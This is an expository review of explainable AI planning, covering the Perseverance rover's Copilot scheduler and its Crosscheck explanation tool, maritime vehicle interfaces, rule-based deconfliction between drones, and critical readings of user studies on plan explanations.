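The guarantees of planning depend on the information available. The proof that no lawful tour with all three photographs fits into 11 units of battery covers every possible flight in the model. Identifying a minimal conflict requires the same kind of proof, and model reconciliation relies on comparing a plan with the best one in a model.

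Suppose a drone with a learned policy instead attempts the task in a simulator 100 times and never completes it lawfully. If the attempts are independent, the operator can be 95% confident that this policy succeeds less than about 3% of the time under those conditions. The trials don't show whether a different policy could succeed. With a language-model agent on the open internet, the operator may not even be able to repeat the attempt, because websites and other people's behaviour will have changed.

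One argument for the unified approach is that a proof from a planning model is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the table of flight legs leaves out the wind, a realistic simulator may predict the drone's next flight better than the proof does. The written model still has an advantage when the prediction fails, because the operator can find the wrong figure and work out the effects of correcting it.

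The fields can therefore usefully share questions, ways of checking records and ways of presenting explanations, but a method loses its guarantee when it is applied to an agent without a suitable model. For example, if an operator is told that there was no lawful way to photograph all three sites, they need to know whether a program proved this from the table of legs or only failed to find a way in 100 simulated flights.

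## Uses from drones to space robots

The people who plan the days of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars often need to know why an activity is missing from the schedule. The program that draws up the schedule can leave out an activity that would have fitted, so its failure to place something proves very little. The planners have a tool that explains such omissions, and it is the only application in this table to have reached regular use:

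| Application | How far it went | Point of comparison | Who receives the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule of a Mars rover | in operation | the activities people requested, with their constraints | science planners on Earth |
| Boat without a crew | field trial on a river | a simpler imitation of the boat's control software | operators |
| Chat interface for remote vehicles | simulator | the mission and its progress | operators |
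| Right of way between moving agents | computer game | rules that all agents share | the person whose path is blocked |

Krarup and colleagues, like many planning researchers, also tested their methods on problems about planetary rovers. These tests involved no spacecraft, so they are not evidence of use in space.

### Why an activity is missing from the rover's day

On most earlier Mars rover missions, people scheduled the day's activities by hand. For Perseverance, which landed on 18 February 2021, a program on Earth called Copilot does much of this work. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes the scheduler and Crosscheck, the tool that explains its results. The three researchers worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA.

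Copilot starts from a list of activities, such as drives and photographs. Each activity has a priority, an expected duration, periods in which it may start, equipment it needs and sometimes other activities that must come first. Two activities that both need the arm cannot overlap. The battery must stay above a minimum level and charges only while the rover sleeps, so the program also has to schedule sleep. It has to schedule heating too, because the motors and some instruments must be warm before use.

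The program schedules activities in order of priority and never moves one after giving it a time. It drops any activity for which no suitable time is left. JPL chose this crude method because a scheduler with the same core algorithm would later run on the rover, whose processor is roughly a thousand times slower than a desktop chip from 2016. Using the method on Earth first would also prepare the team for the onboard scheduler.

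A scheduler like this would work badly for the drone. Suppose it obeys the ban on crossing the school, plans a separate flight from H for each photograph, and takes them in the order A, B, C. The flight to A and back uses 4 of the 11 units of battery. The flight to B needs 8 and only 7 are left, so the scheduler drops B and adds C, which needs 6. But the flight to B passes A, so the drone could have photographed both for 8 units. The two photographs don't conflict, and the scheduler drops B because it has already committed to a separate flight to A.

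Crosscheck therefore begins by finding the earliest step at which the missing activity would have failed. It moves the activity halfway up the priority list and runs the scheduler again, so that only the activities above it are placed first. If the activity now fits, the step is further down the list; otherwise, it is at that point or further up. Crosscheck halves the remaining range each time, so a list of 64 activities takes about six runs. For the drone, it would find that B fits when it comes first and fails once the flight to A is scheduled. Changing anything that the scheduler places after that step would not get B into the schedule.

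Some requirements depend on other activities being in the list. For example, an activity may require the drill to be stowed first, and either of two earlier activities would stow it. Crosscheck ignores this requirement until both earlier activities are included. Otherwise it would identify a step as the problem just because the drill had not been stowed yet.

The halving also assumes that once an activity fails at one step, it keeps failing as the list ahead of it grows. This may not always be true. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, notes that activities in the same heating zone can share a warm-up, which saves energy, so adding another activity from that zone could allow one that had needed too much energy to fit again. Crosscheck would then still find a step at which the activity stops fitting, but possibly not the earliest one.

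Once it has the step, Crosscheck looks for the cause. For each constraint, the scheduler has worked out the periods in which the activity could run. If no time satisfies every constraint, Crosscheck examines each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops at the first size where it finds a clash. The result is a minimal conflict among that activity's constraints.

If every constraint allowed just one unbroken period, Crosscheck would only need to check pairs, because a conflict would mean that the latest start fell after the earliest finish, and those two times come from at most two constraints. Larger conflicts require constraints with gaps. Suppose one constraint allows 9 to 10 and 12 to 13 o'clock, another allows 9 to 10 and 15 to 16, and a third allows 12 to 13 and 15 to 16. Any two of them share an hour, but no hour suits all three. In realistic plans, Agrawal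 and colleagues never found a conflict involving more than three constraints. Because Crosscheck stops at the smallest size of conflict it finds, a planner who resolves a conflicting pair may discover a conflict among three constraints on the next run.

Sometimes an activity cannot be scheduled even though there is a time that meets all its own constraints. The whole plan may have too little energy or too high a peak load. The naps and heating that the activity needs can also cause the failure, if a nap becomes too short or the warm-up falls at a time when the heater must not run. Different reasons can apply at different times of day, and Crosscheck lists them all.

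An energy shortage usually has more than one cause. The planner can click on a time to see everything that had used energy up to then, listed from largest to smallest. In one example, warming up the drive system had used about 232 watt-hours and warming up the arm about 162, while the next item, the mast, had used only 19. In the 2020 version, the list also included activities from before the battery was last full, which could not have contributed to the shortage.

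Crosscheck identified the constraints involved, but the planner still had to decide what to change. The period in which an activity may start can often be widened, but an activity that needs the arm will always need it. Crosscheck did not explicitly suggest changes, which Agrawal and colleagues left to future work.

Science planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions while JPL was developing it. Agrawal and colleagues say that in most cases the planners could tell from the notes what they had to change, but they give no figures and did not compare the tool with anything else. They also report that people without a scheduling background did not know some of the terms, and that users had to know about the priority order to understand everything on the screen.

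The argument against explaining the algorithm does not hold for every system. A drone's operator does not need heuristic values when the planner has searched properly for the best plan. But if a scheduler never reconsiders its decisions, the order in which it made them can be the whole reason an activity is missing.

Earlier missions gave their operators less help. Agrawal and colleagues describe MAPGEN, a planning tool for the Mars Exploration Rovers, which let people drag an activity to its earliest or latest possible start but did not show them why the planner could not do what they wanted. For Rosetta, a European spacecraft that orbited a comet, operators had a static display of the scheduler's rounds and had to infer at which round an observation had lost its place. The Rosetta operators' problem was simpler, because the scientific campaigns competed for resources but did not depend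 on one another.

### When the scheduler moved to Mars

By March 2021, Copilot was scheduling the rover's sleep and heating every day, and Crosscheck was part of the same ground system, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). The onboard planner took over normal operations on 5 October 2023, but Crosscheck remained in use on Earth. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) presented Crosscheck in February 2025 as the tool that shows why an activity cannot be scheduled, and a JPL talk the following month still listed it among the planning software. The onboard planner was still in use in October 2026, when *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) described how it reduces wasted time and energy.

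By 25 September 2025, the rover's planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, or sols, and had run its scheduler 10,688 times, about 16 times per sol. By December the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 sols, according to Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%. These figures describe the scheduler, not the effect of the explanations.

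The move to Mars also made explanation harder. Crosscheck explains the schedule that Copilot draws up on Earth, but the rover reschedules when an activity fails, ends early or runs late. Connell and colleagues warn that the schedule on board can therefore differ greatly from the one on the ground. The system is meant to be flexible because activities on the earlier Curiosity rover had finished on average 28% sooner than predicted, and its fixed schedule left much of the time saved unused.

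So an explanation that describes Copilot's schedule correctly can still be wrong about what will happen on Mars. Planners on Earth have to predict the battery level and the temperatures, and they do so cautiously. They can mark an activity as optional, so that the rover carries it out only if it has the resources. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues note in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (2025) that optional activities tend to run even when the ground model shows too little energy for them. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of these activities succeeded. If Crosscheck attributes a missing photograph to a lack of energy, planners may do better to make the photograph optional than to give up something else for it.

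Operators also had wrong ideas about how the scheduler chooses. Hazelrig and colleagues say that people expected the rover to be clever about saving heat or time awake, and were surprised at how "dumb" it was. Nine times out of ten, the scheduler starts an activity as early as the planners allow, even if waiting would save energy. The team taught operators to expect this and built a ground tool that saves energy within the permitted periods. Chakraborti and colleagues' form of model reconciliation would not have helped, because it corrects people until they see that a plan is optimal, and these plans often are not optimal.

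Other surprises had no explanation that operators could look up. Hardware limits forced the engineers to add workarounds that reduce the rover's safety margins in ways the operators can't see. Hazelrig and colleagues write that, as a result, the rover at times seems not to obey the laws of physics. In March 2025 the mission was also using three unreconciled models of the power supply. An explanation based on one model could contradict the others, and a planner would have no simple way to know which to believe.

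The team works out what the rover did from the data it sends back. A program called AutoRML copies the original plan and changes the timings to match the data, and a dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day. People can see from this comparison of a plan with a trajectory that an activity moved or vanished, but they need the diagnostic data that the rover also sends to find out why.

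Much of the operators' trust came from testing, training and limits on the first plans. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes a test campaign that covered 154 requirements before the first release. More than 150 staff had completed a training course by the time the planner took control. For the first plans, the ground software added constraints that kept activities in a familiar order and limited how far they could shift. Connell and colleagues say that earning trust and getting agreement on the new process was often harder than developing the software. By March 2025, the mission had not gone back to fixed schedules for normal planning.

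### Vehicles at sea

At sea, the operator may be able to question a vehicle during its mission. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and the company SeeByte built MIRIAM, a chat interface for people supervising vehicles they cannot see, such as those underwater. The operator can ask about the vehicle's plan, aims, past activities and progress, and MIRIAM also warns of faults without being asked. *MIRIAM*, by Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, describes a planned demonstration of the interface with SeeByte's control software and a simulator.

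*MIRIAM* (2018) describes a version of the interface that had no live link to the vehicles and could not explain the causes of their actions, and leaves both for future work. From such an interface, the drone's operator could learn that the photograph of C is missing, but not that the lawful detour would have stranded the drone. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a related interface for asking a vehicle what it is doing and why.

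Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues found evidence that MIRIAM helped people maintain situation awareness, or keep track of what is going on, whatever their cognitive style. Situation awareness is a sensible thing to test in someone who has to notice a fault in time, but it doesn't measure whether they could judge if the vehicle had chosen well. To do that, they would need to know its alternatives.

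*Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain*, from the Scottish Research Partnership in Engineering (SRPE), describes Heriot-Watt software that explains why an uncrewed boat activates one behaviour or another. It derives the causes from a surrogate model that imitates the boat's control software. The researchers tested the explanation software in a trial on the Charles River in Boston.

A river trial can show that such software works with a real vehicle in real currents. It is a poorer test of whether the software's reasons are right, because a short trial may not include the situations in which the surrogate and the boat behave differently. Gavriilidis's Heriot-Watt thesis, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, reports satisfactory imitation with both surrogates and language models. It also compares styles of explanation by how much they improve situation awareness.

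### Who gives way?

Drones that share airspace need rules about who goes first. In *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019) propose a method of deconfliction, or keeping agents' paths from colliding, which they tested in a computer game, not on aircraft. Agents whose paths cross would decide who goes first by arguing from the rules, and the argument would then explain the decision.

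Each rule becomes an argument, with a small program that checks whether an agent can use it in the current situation. The designer also specifies which arguments defeat which. The agents then take turns answering each other's last argument until one has no answer and loses.

Suppose the operator's drone and a delivery drone both need the airspace over B. One rule gives priority to the drone with less battery, but another gives priority to a drone carrying medicine over one that isn't, regardless of their batteries. The operator's drone has 7 units left and the delivery drone has 20, so the operator's drone claims priority under the first rule. The delivery drone responds that it is carrying medicine. No rule defeats that argument, so the operator's drone has to wait.

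The explanation can give only the winning argument, or it can also include a losing one, as in "you have less battery, but the other drone is carrying medicine." The longer version is a contrastive explanation. Without it, an operator who knows only the battery rule would think the delivery drone had ignored it.

Each agent checks its arguments against its own beliefs, which Raymond and colleagues acknowledge may be mistaken. If someone had unloaded the medicine without updating the delivery drone's records, the drone would still win the argument. It would wrongly get priority, even though the explanation accurately reported the argument.

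In the game, Busy Barracks, a player crosses a grid on which eight computer-controlled agents are also moving. The player starts with 50 units of fuel and loses 1 for each move or wait, 5 for each collision and 1 for every ten seconds that pass. The fuel left at the end is the score. Exactly four of the agents have right of way over the player, and all eight follow the rules perfectly. Raymond and colleagues recruited 35 people at their university and gave each of them one of three sets of rules. Everyone played one round with hints drawn from the agents' arguments and one without. In interviews afterwards, the players described the hints like this:

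| Rules in the game | Players | What they said about the hints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 6 found them not useful |
| 4 | 12 | 4 found them not useful, 5 used them to confirm their own reasoning |
| 9 | 12 | 9 found them very useful and mainly relied on them |

The scores fit these comments. With nine rules, players scored higher with hints than without (p = 0.019), but with two rules they scored higher without hints (p = 0.03). Hints also reduced collisions more with nine rules than with two or four. The evidence on time is weaker, because a test across all three groups found no significant difference (p = 0.16). Only a direct comparison of the two-rule and nine-rule groups found one (p = 0.04), although the paper reports its hypothesis about time as confirmed. Because the groups were small and there were many tests, some of the weaker results may be due to chance.

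The players had all the information they needed in both rounds, so the hints saved them the work of applying the rules. The hints also nearly gave away the answer, because the winning argument shows who has priority. The game therefore measures how well the hints support a quick decision. A player who relied on them through nine rules may not know those rules any better afterwards.

A real airspace would also be harder to predict than the game. The agents in the game share one set of rules and never make mistakes, so a player who understands the rules can predict them exactly. In a real airspace, a pilot who gives way correctly can still collide with a drone that runs an older version of the rules.

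### What the person can still change

A radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*), and the rover can communicate only at certain times, so nobody can watch it skip a photograph, ask why and overrule it. Explanations are useful before the plan leaves Earth, when planners can still change a constraint, and after the data return, when they can use what they learn in the next plan. The operator of a vehicle at sea may be able to step in during the mission, so an unprompted warning about a fault can be more useful than a complete account the next day. In Busy Barracks, a player loses fuel by thinking for too long, so they can probably use no more than two short reasons.

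The usefulness of an explanation depends as much on what people can do about it as on when they get it. The rover's science planners set many of the constraints themselves, so they benefit from knowing which ones clash. A Busy Barracks player can't change the rules or persuade an agent to make an exception, so a list of possible rule changes would only slow them down. The drone's operator can drop a photograph or fit a bigger battery before take-off, so they also benefit from knowing which constraints clash. But if another drone claims the airspace over B during the flight, the operator, like the player, can't change that restriction.

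These uses also differ in how far people can rely on the model behind the explanation. Copilot and the rover share their core algorithm, so what Crosscheck shows about the order of decisions largely holds on Mars, but its predictions of energy and temperature may not. The boat's operators depend on a model that imitates its control software.

A trusted model can be useful even when the planner is opaque. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes chosen by an AI model that can interpret images. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says that human route planners had no input. According to Buntz, engineers used Anthropic's Claude to turn images and slope data from orbit into waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, they ran them through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000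 variables.

The engineers could decide whether a route was safe to send without knowing why the AI model had chosen it. If a geologist had asked why the rover could not pass closer to an interesting rock, the engineers could have run the closer route through the same simulation and compared the two.

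## What experiments with people found

A geologist who compares two routes for the rover might like the explanation, understand the rover better, trust it more or ask for better routes in future. Researchers measure these four results in different ways:

| Result | How researchers measure it | What it would mean for the drone's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | ratings, or a choice between two explanations | they prefer an answer about the battery to one about the search |
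| Understanding | people's ratings of their own understanding, or a test | they can say what the drone would do with 12 units of battery |
| Trust | ratings, or how often people follow the system's advice | they let the drone fly without checking its plan |
| Performance | scores, time or errors in a task | they choose a better set of photographs |

An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. For example, the operator may feel that they understand the drone but still predict its next flight wrongly. Higher trust is an improvement only if the drone is reliable enough to justify it.

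### How people explain plans themselves

One way to design explanations is to study how people explain plans. After a 2021 study by Krarup and colleagues collected people's questions about plans, Krarup, Coles and colleagues collected people's answers in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026). For the 2026 study, they recruited 20 people online and gave each of them four problems, about delivering meat and cereals, a satellite, building houses and a rover. Participants read a full description of each problem, saw the best plan, and then explained why adding a certain constraint made the plan worse or the problem impossible. Each problem had two constraints, so the study produced 160 explanations, most of them a couple of sentences long.

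Two researchers independently sorted the explanations into causal ones, which gave a reason for the difference, and descriptive ones, which only described it. In the satellite problem, a descriptive explanation is that the new plan has more steps because it uses two instruments, while a causal one is that the first instrument can't take one of the required images, so the satellite needs both. Of the 160 explanations, 123 were causal.

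The researchers also looked for the simplification of the problem that each explanation implied. For example, someone who blames the longer trip on the meat spoiling implies that the trip would be shorter if meat did not spoil. The researchers found at least one simplification in 151 of the explanations. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly any reason a participant could give would count. They counted any mention of a condition, duration or quantity in the problem, since all of these can be simplified away.

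Krarup and colleagues expected most people to give a single cause. However, slightly less than half of the explanations (71 of 151) contained only one simplification, while 43 contained two, 30 three and 7 four or five. The test for single causes was not significant (p = 0.26). The paper still recommends minimal explanations, but this result gives little support for that.

All the tests also treat the 160 explanations as independent, although each person wrote eight. Someone who tends to give causes will probably do so in most of their answers, so the evidence is weaker than 160 answers from 160 people would be. The 77% share of causal explanations is probably high enough to pass a stricter test, but the finding that 60% of the simplifications made the two plans equally good may not pass one.

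Of the 265 simplifications in the paper's count, 159 made the plans equally good, and 127 of those also left the original plan's cost unchanged. The program of Krarup and colleagues now looks for this kind first. But 48 had no effect on the difference between the plans, and more than half of those came from one question about the satellite. Participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite can do this while doing something else. A program that imitated people's explanations too closely would repeat such mistakes. Unlike the participants, a program can check a suspected cause by removing it and planning again.

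Nobody in this study had to learn anything from the explanations. The results show what people say when they know the whole problem, but not what would help an operator who knows only part of it.

### Explanations from beliefs and goals

People often explain their own actions by what they believed, wanted and preferred. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a program that builds explanations from the same elements. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent has a tree of goals with ready-made ways of achieving them. At some points in the tree it must carry out every branch, and at others it chooses one. It can choose an option only if it believes that any condition attached to that option is true.

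To explain an action, the program collects three kinds of reason from the tree:

- **desires**, which are the goals that the action served;
- **beliefs**, which are the conditions that made the action possible and the unmet conditions that ruled out other options;
- **valuings**, which are the agent's preferences for the options it chose over others that were available.

Suppose the drone is at B with 7 units of battery, and its tree offers a choice between photographing C and going home. Photographing C requires at least 6 units. If the drone chooses C, it can cross the school or, with at least 8 units, go round it. The drone crosses the school, and the operator asks why. The full explanation is that the drone wanted to photograph C, had enough battery to do so, preferred this to going home and lacked the battery for the detour. It also includes the conditions of the earlier flights from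 H to A and from A to B.

Winikoff treats a contrastive question as a filter on this explanation. The program drops the conditions of earlier actions and the goals that both options share. If the operator asks why the drone crossed the school rather than going round it, the program would leave out the goal of photographing C, because both routes lead there. It would answer only that the drone had enough battery for the crossing but not for the detour. If the operator doesn't name an alternative, the program combines the answers for all the alternatives available at that point.

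In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts. If someone asks why the agent did not take a colleague's card, only two remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. But if someone asks why it fetched its card rather than going to the coffee shop, the paper's definition keeps all six parts, including one unrelated to the shop: Ann, a colleague who has coffee in her office, was out.

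On average, though, the filter shortens explanations considerably. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full and contrastive explanations of their actions. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive one stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one became.

### Sometimes worse than no explanation

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. Of 161 responses, 57 were unusable because the participants had failed attention checks or given inconsistent ratings of trust. The remaining 104 people formed three groups of about 35, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanations. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

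| Measure | Contrastive compared with full | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | contrastive preferred in scenarios 1 and 2, full in 3 and 4, neither in 5 and 6 | not asked |
| Rated quality and level of detail | no significant difference | not asked |
| Rated own understanding | contrastive higher in scenario 2 only | not asked |
| Trust | contrastive higher for both systems | no significant difference |
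| Belief that the system acted correctly | contrastive higher in scenarios 1 and 2 | full lower in scenarios 3 and 4 |

The evidence on trust is the most consistent. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the rescue drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042). The evidence on understanding is much weaker, because the difference was significant in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041), and six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time.

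In scenarios 3 and 4, people who had read a full explanation were less convinced that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff describes this as a loss of trust, but the differences in trust itself were not significant. Yet these were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suggests that an explanation that is too long or complex may reduce confidence. A list of reasons may also give people more to disagree with than a bare report of what the robot did.

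The preference for full explanations is easier to understand. In scenario 3, the contrastive explanation explained why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Anyone who had not thought of tossing the pancake would not have wondered about that choice. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves, as the drone's operator does.

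Both systems in the study behaved well, so it was reasonable to trust them. The study does not show whether a contrastive explanation would help people notice that an agent had chosen badly, which an operator also needs to know. People who trusted technology in general also tended to give both systems higher trust ratings, with correlations of 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone.

In an experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, cited by Winikoff, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. However, the contrastive explanations made people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

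### Choosing among conflicting goals

Minimal conflicts are well suited to a test of performance, because people who know which of their wishes conflict should be able to choose better among them. Eifler and her co-workers tested this with a game. The player can see how many points each property of a plan is worth, but the planner has no access to this information. The player chooses the properties that the plan must have, the planner searches for such a plan, and the player can then revise the choice. Some players can also ask why the plan lacks a certain property.

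In the first trial, Eifler and Hoffmann had three colleagues play with explanations and three without. Those with explanations all reached 9 of the 14 possible points, in 6.3 rounds on average. Of the other three, one gave up after five rounds, and the remaining two averaged 8.5 points in ten rounds. The groups were too small for a half-point difference to mean much. The players' comments were more useful. Almost all had begun by demanding too much at once, and most complained that they couldn't ask why no plan existed, a feature that was not ready.

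Eifler, Brandao and colleagues included this question in a much larger experiment, reported in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022). Crowd workers had up to 30 minutes and earned £5 plus up to £2.50 depending on their score. For each of three problems, 50 people played with explanations and 50 without. Many people played more than one problem, always in the same group.

| Problem | Properties | Minimal conflicts | Did explanations raise the average score? | p after 30 minutes |
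|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | yes, throughout | 0.01 |
| Parcel deliveries | 15 | 37 | yes, from 15 minutes on | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | not significantly | 0.88 |

Players rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three problems, including the rover problem, where the two groups finished with almost the same scores.

Eifler and colleagues think the rover problem required more practice. Among players with explanations, those who had played before did better than newcomers. But people who are good at such games may be more likely to come back. When the researchers compared only returning players, those with explanations still did not do significantly better than those without (p = 0.40 after 30 minutes).

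Another possible reason is that the rover problem had more conflicts between just two properties, as Eifler, Brandao and colleagues note in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, apparently an earlier version of the study with 40 people per problem. Such conflicts are easy to find and remember, so players may have needed less help with them.

The way the researchers selected players probably made the explanations look more effective. They excluded people who had never asked a question, but could only do this in the group with explanations. If those people were also less motivated, the exclusion removed the least motivated players from that group only.

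The higher scores don't necessarily mean that players understood the problem better, though Eifler and colleagues take them as a sign of this. When a player asks why the plan lacks a property, the tool sometimes shows that the plan could have it. The player can then add the property and collect the points without learning anything about the conflicts. Asking players which wishes conflict, without letting them use the tool, would be a better test of understanding.

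The researchers also asked players who had received no explanations what they would have liked explained. About 16% of the answers concerned conflicts between properties. Another 14% concerned the rules of the problem, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. A list of conflicts would not directly answer that question. The player needs information about the model, which model reconciliation provides.

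The study of lying that Chakraborti and colleagues describe in their survey of model reconciliation asked people what they thought of lying, so it doesn't show whether a correction works. To find that out, researchers would have to check what people expect afterwards. For example, after the drone corrects the operator's estimate of the detour's cost, the operator should be able to predict that the drone will skip a photograph.

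### Asking in ordinary language

In these experiments, players asked questions by selecting properties from a list. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* describes a system that lets people type their questions. It uses language models for the wording and leaves the planning to a planner:

1. A language model suggests one to three questions. The user can choose one or type their own.
2. A second language model identifies the kind of question and the goals it refers to.
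3. A conventional program computes the minimal conflicts and minimal correction sets for those goals.
4. A third language model puts the result into ordinary English and answers follow-up questions about it.

Suppose the drone's current plan is to photograph A and B while obeying the ban, and the operator types "How could I get C as well?" The second language model classifies this as a "how" question about the photograph of C. The conflict program finds that adding C requires giving up either the photograph of B or the ban. The third language model then writes a reply explaining that the operator would have to skip B or fly over the school.

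The second model can also answer simple questions itself, such as what the user can ask. If the user mentions a new goal, another language model translates it into temporal logic. The researchers switched the translation off for their experiment so that all participants had the same goals.

In the experiment, 66 crowd workers used the chat, and 65 used fixed questions with standard answers. Both groups had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities, such as homework, music lessons and drinks with friends. The activities had 224 minimal conflicts among them. As in the earlier games, each activity was worth points, and a higher score earned a larger bonus.

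| | Chat | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The scores did not differ significantly, but chat users gave significantly higher ratings for how much the explanations helped them improve their plans and made the task easier. They also asked fewer questions, partly because one typed question could replace several fixed ones. For example, when someone asked whether they could add any other activities, the system checked each activity separately. On average, a chat user's questions led to 41.7 such checks. The number of questions is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives a total of 1,679 for the chat group, or about 25 per person.

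The system had suggested about 62% of the questions participants asked in the chat. The researchers had added the suggestions because people in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions. Participants in the 2021 study by Krarup and colleagues had plenty of questions, but they only had to write questions about animations, while the pilot's participants had to work out which question would help them with a task.

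Among chat users, those who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33, p = 0.007), but the other group showed no such relationship. The paper suggests that people who use the chat more may benefit more from it. An equally possible explanation is that motivated people both ask more questions and try harder to find a good plan.

The researchers checked 100 of the chat questions by hand and found that the second language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether the third model's answers accurately described the conflicts it received. This is a serious gap because the user may read a wrong answer even if the program computes every conflict correctly. With 224 conflicts, the model often has to leave something out. If it left the ban out of its answer to the drone's operator, the operator would think that skipping B was the only way to photograph C.

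### Where the results agree and clash

Across the studies, people's ratings were a poor guide to their performance. In the rover problem, players found explanations helpful but did not score significantly higher. Chat users gave better ratings than users of fixed questions but scored about the same. Ratings were also a poor guide to whether an explanation was true. In the nurse-scheduling survey, as many people said the unproven explanation made sense as said the correct one did.

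The results seem to conflict on whether giving explanations is better than giving none. Explanations raised scores in two of the three problems Eifler and colleagues used, but Winikoff found no clear benefit and some harm. The tasks were very different. Players in Eifler and colleagues' game needed to know about conflicts to earn points, while Winikoff's participants read about decisions that a robot had already made and had no use for the reasons. The studies also used different kinds of explanation and measured different things. The participants are unlikely to account for the conflicting results, since both studies recruited from the same crowd-working website. Someone would have to give both kinds of explanation to people doing the same task to find out which difference matters.

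The chat experiment doesn't show whether having explanations helps, because everyone in it had them. Its result is compatible with the higher scores in the earlier game. If players benefit mainly from finding out which goals conflict, better wording will not add much once they have that information. Better wording might matter more to people who can't follow the standard answers at all.

The effect of difficulty is less clear. The hints in Busy Barracks helped only when there were many rules, which suggests that people benefit most when a problem is hard to work out alone. But people benefited least in the rover problem, which had the most conflicts of the three. One difference is that the Busy Barracks hints nearly gave away the answer, while players in the rover problem still had to decide which goals to give up, and might have to read several conflicts first.

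Shorter explanations are not always better. In Winikoff's study, contrastive explanations increased trust, but people preferred the full version when the short one left out something they wanted to know. An answer can also be too vague to help people understand, as in the study by Kasenberg and colleagues. Most participants in the study by Krarup and colleagues gave one to three causes, which may be a reasonable starting length if people can ask for more.

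Nearly all these participants were laypeople who spent less than an hour on a problem that someone else had set. Points are a convenient substitute for preferences, but they spare participants the operator's difficult task of deciding how much each photograph is worth. The operator would also use the drone for months, with time to learn from its explanations, and after a few flights might no longer need to ask why it skips a photograph near the school.
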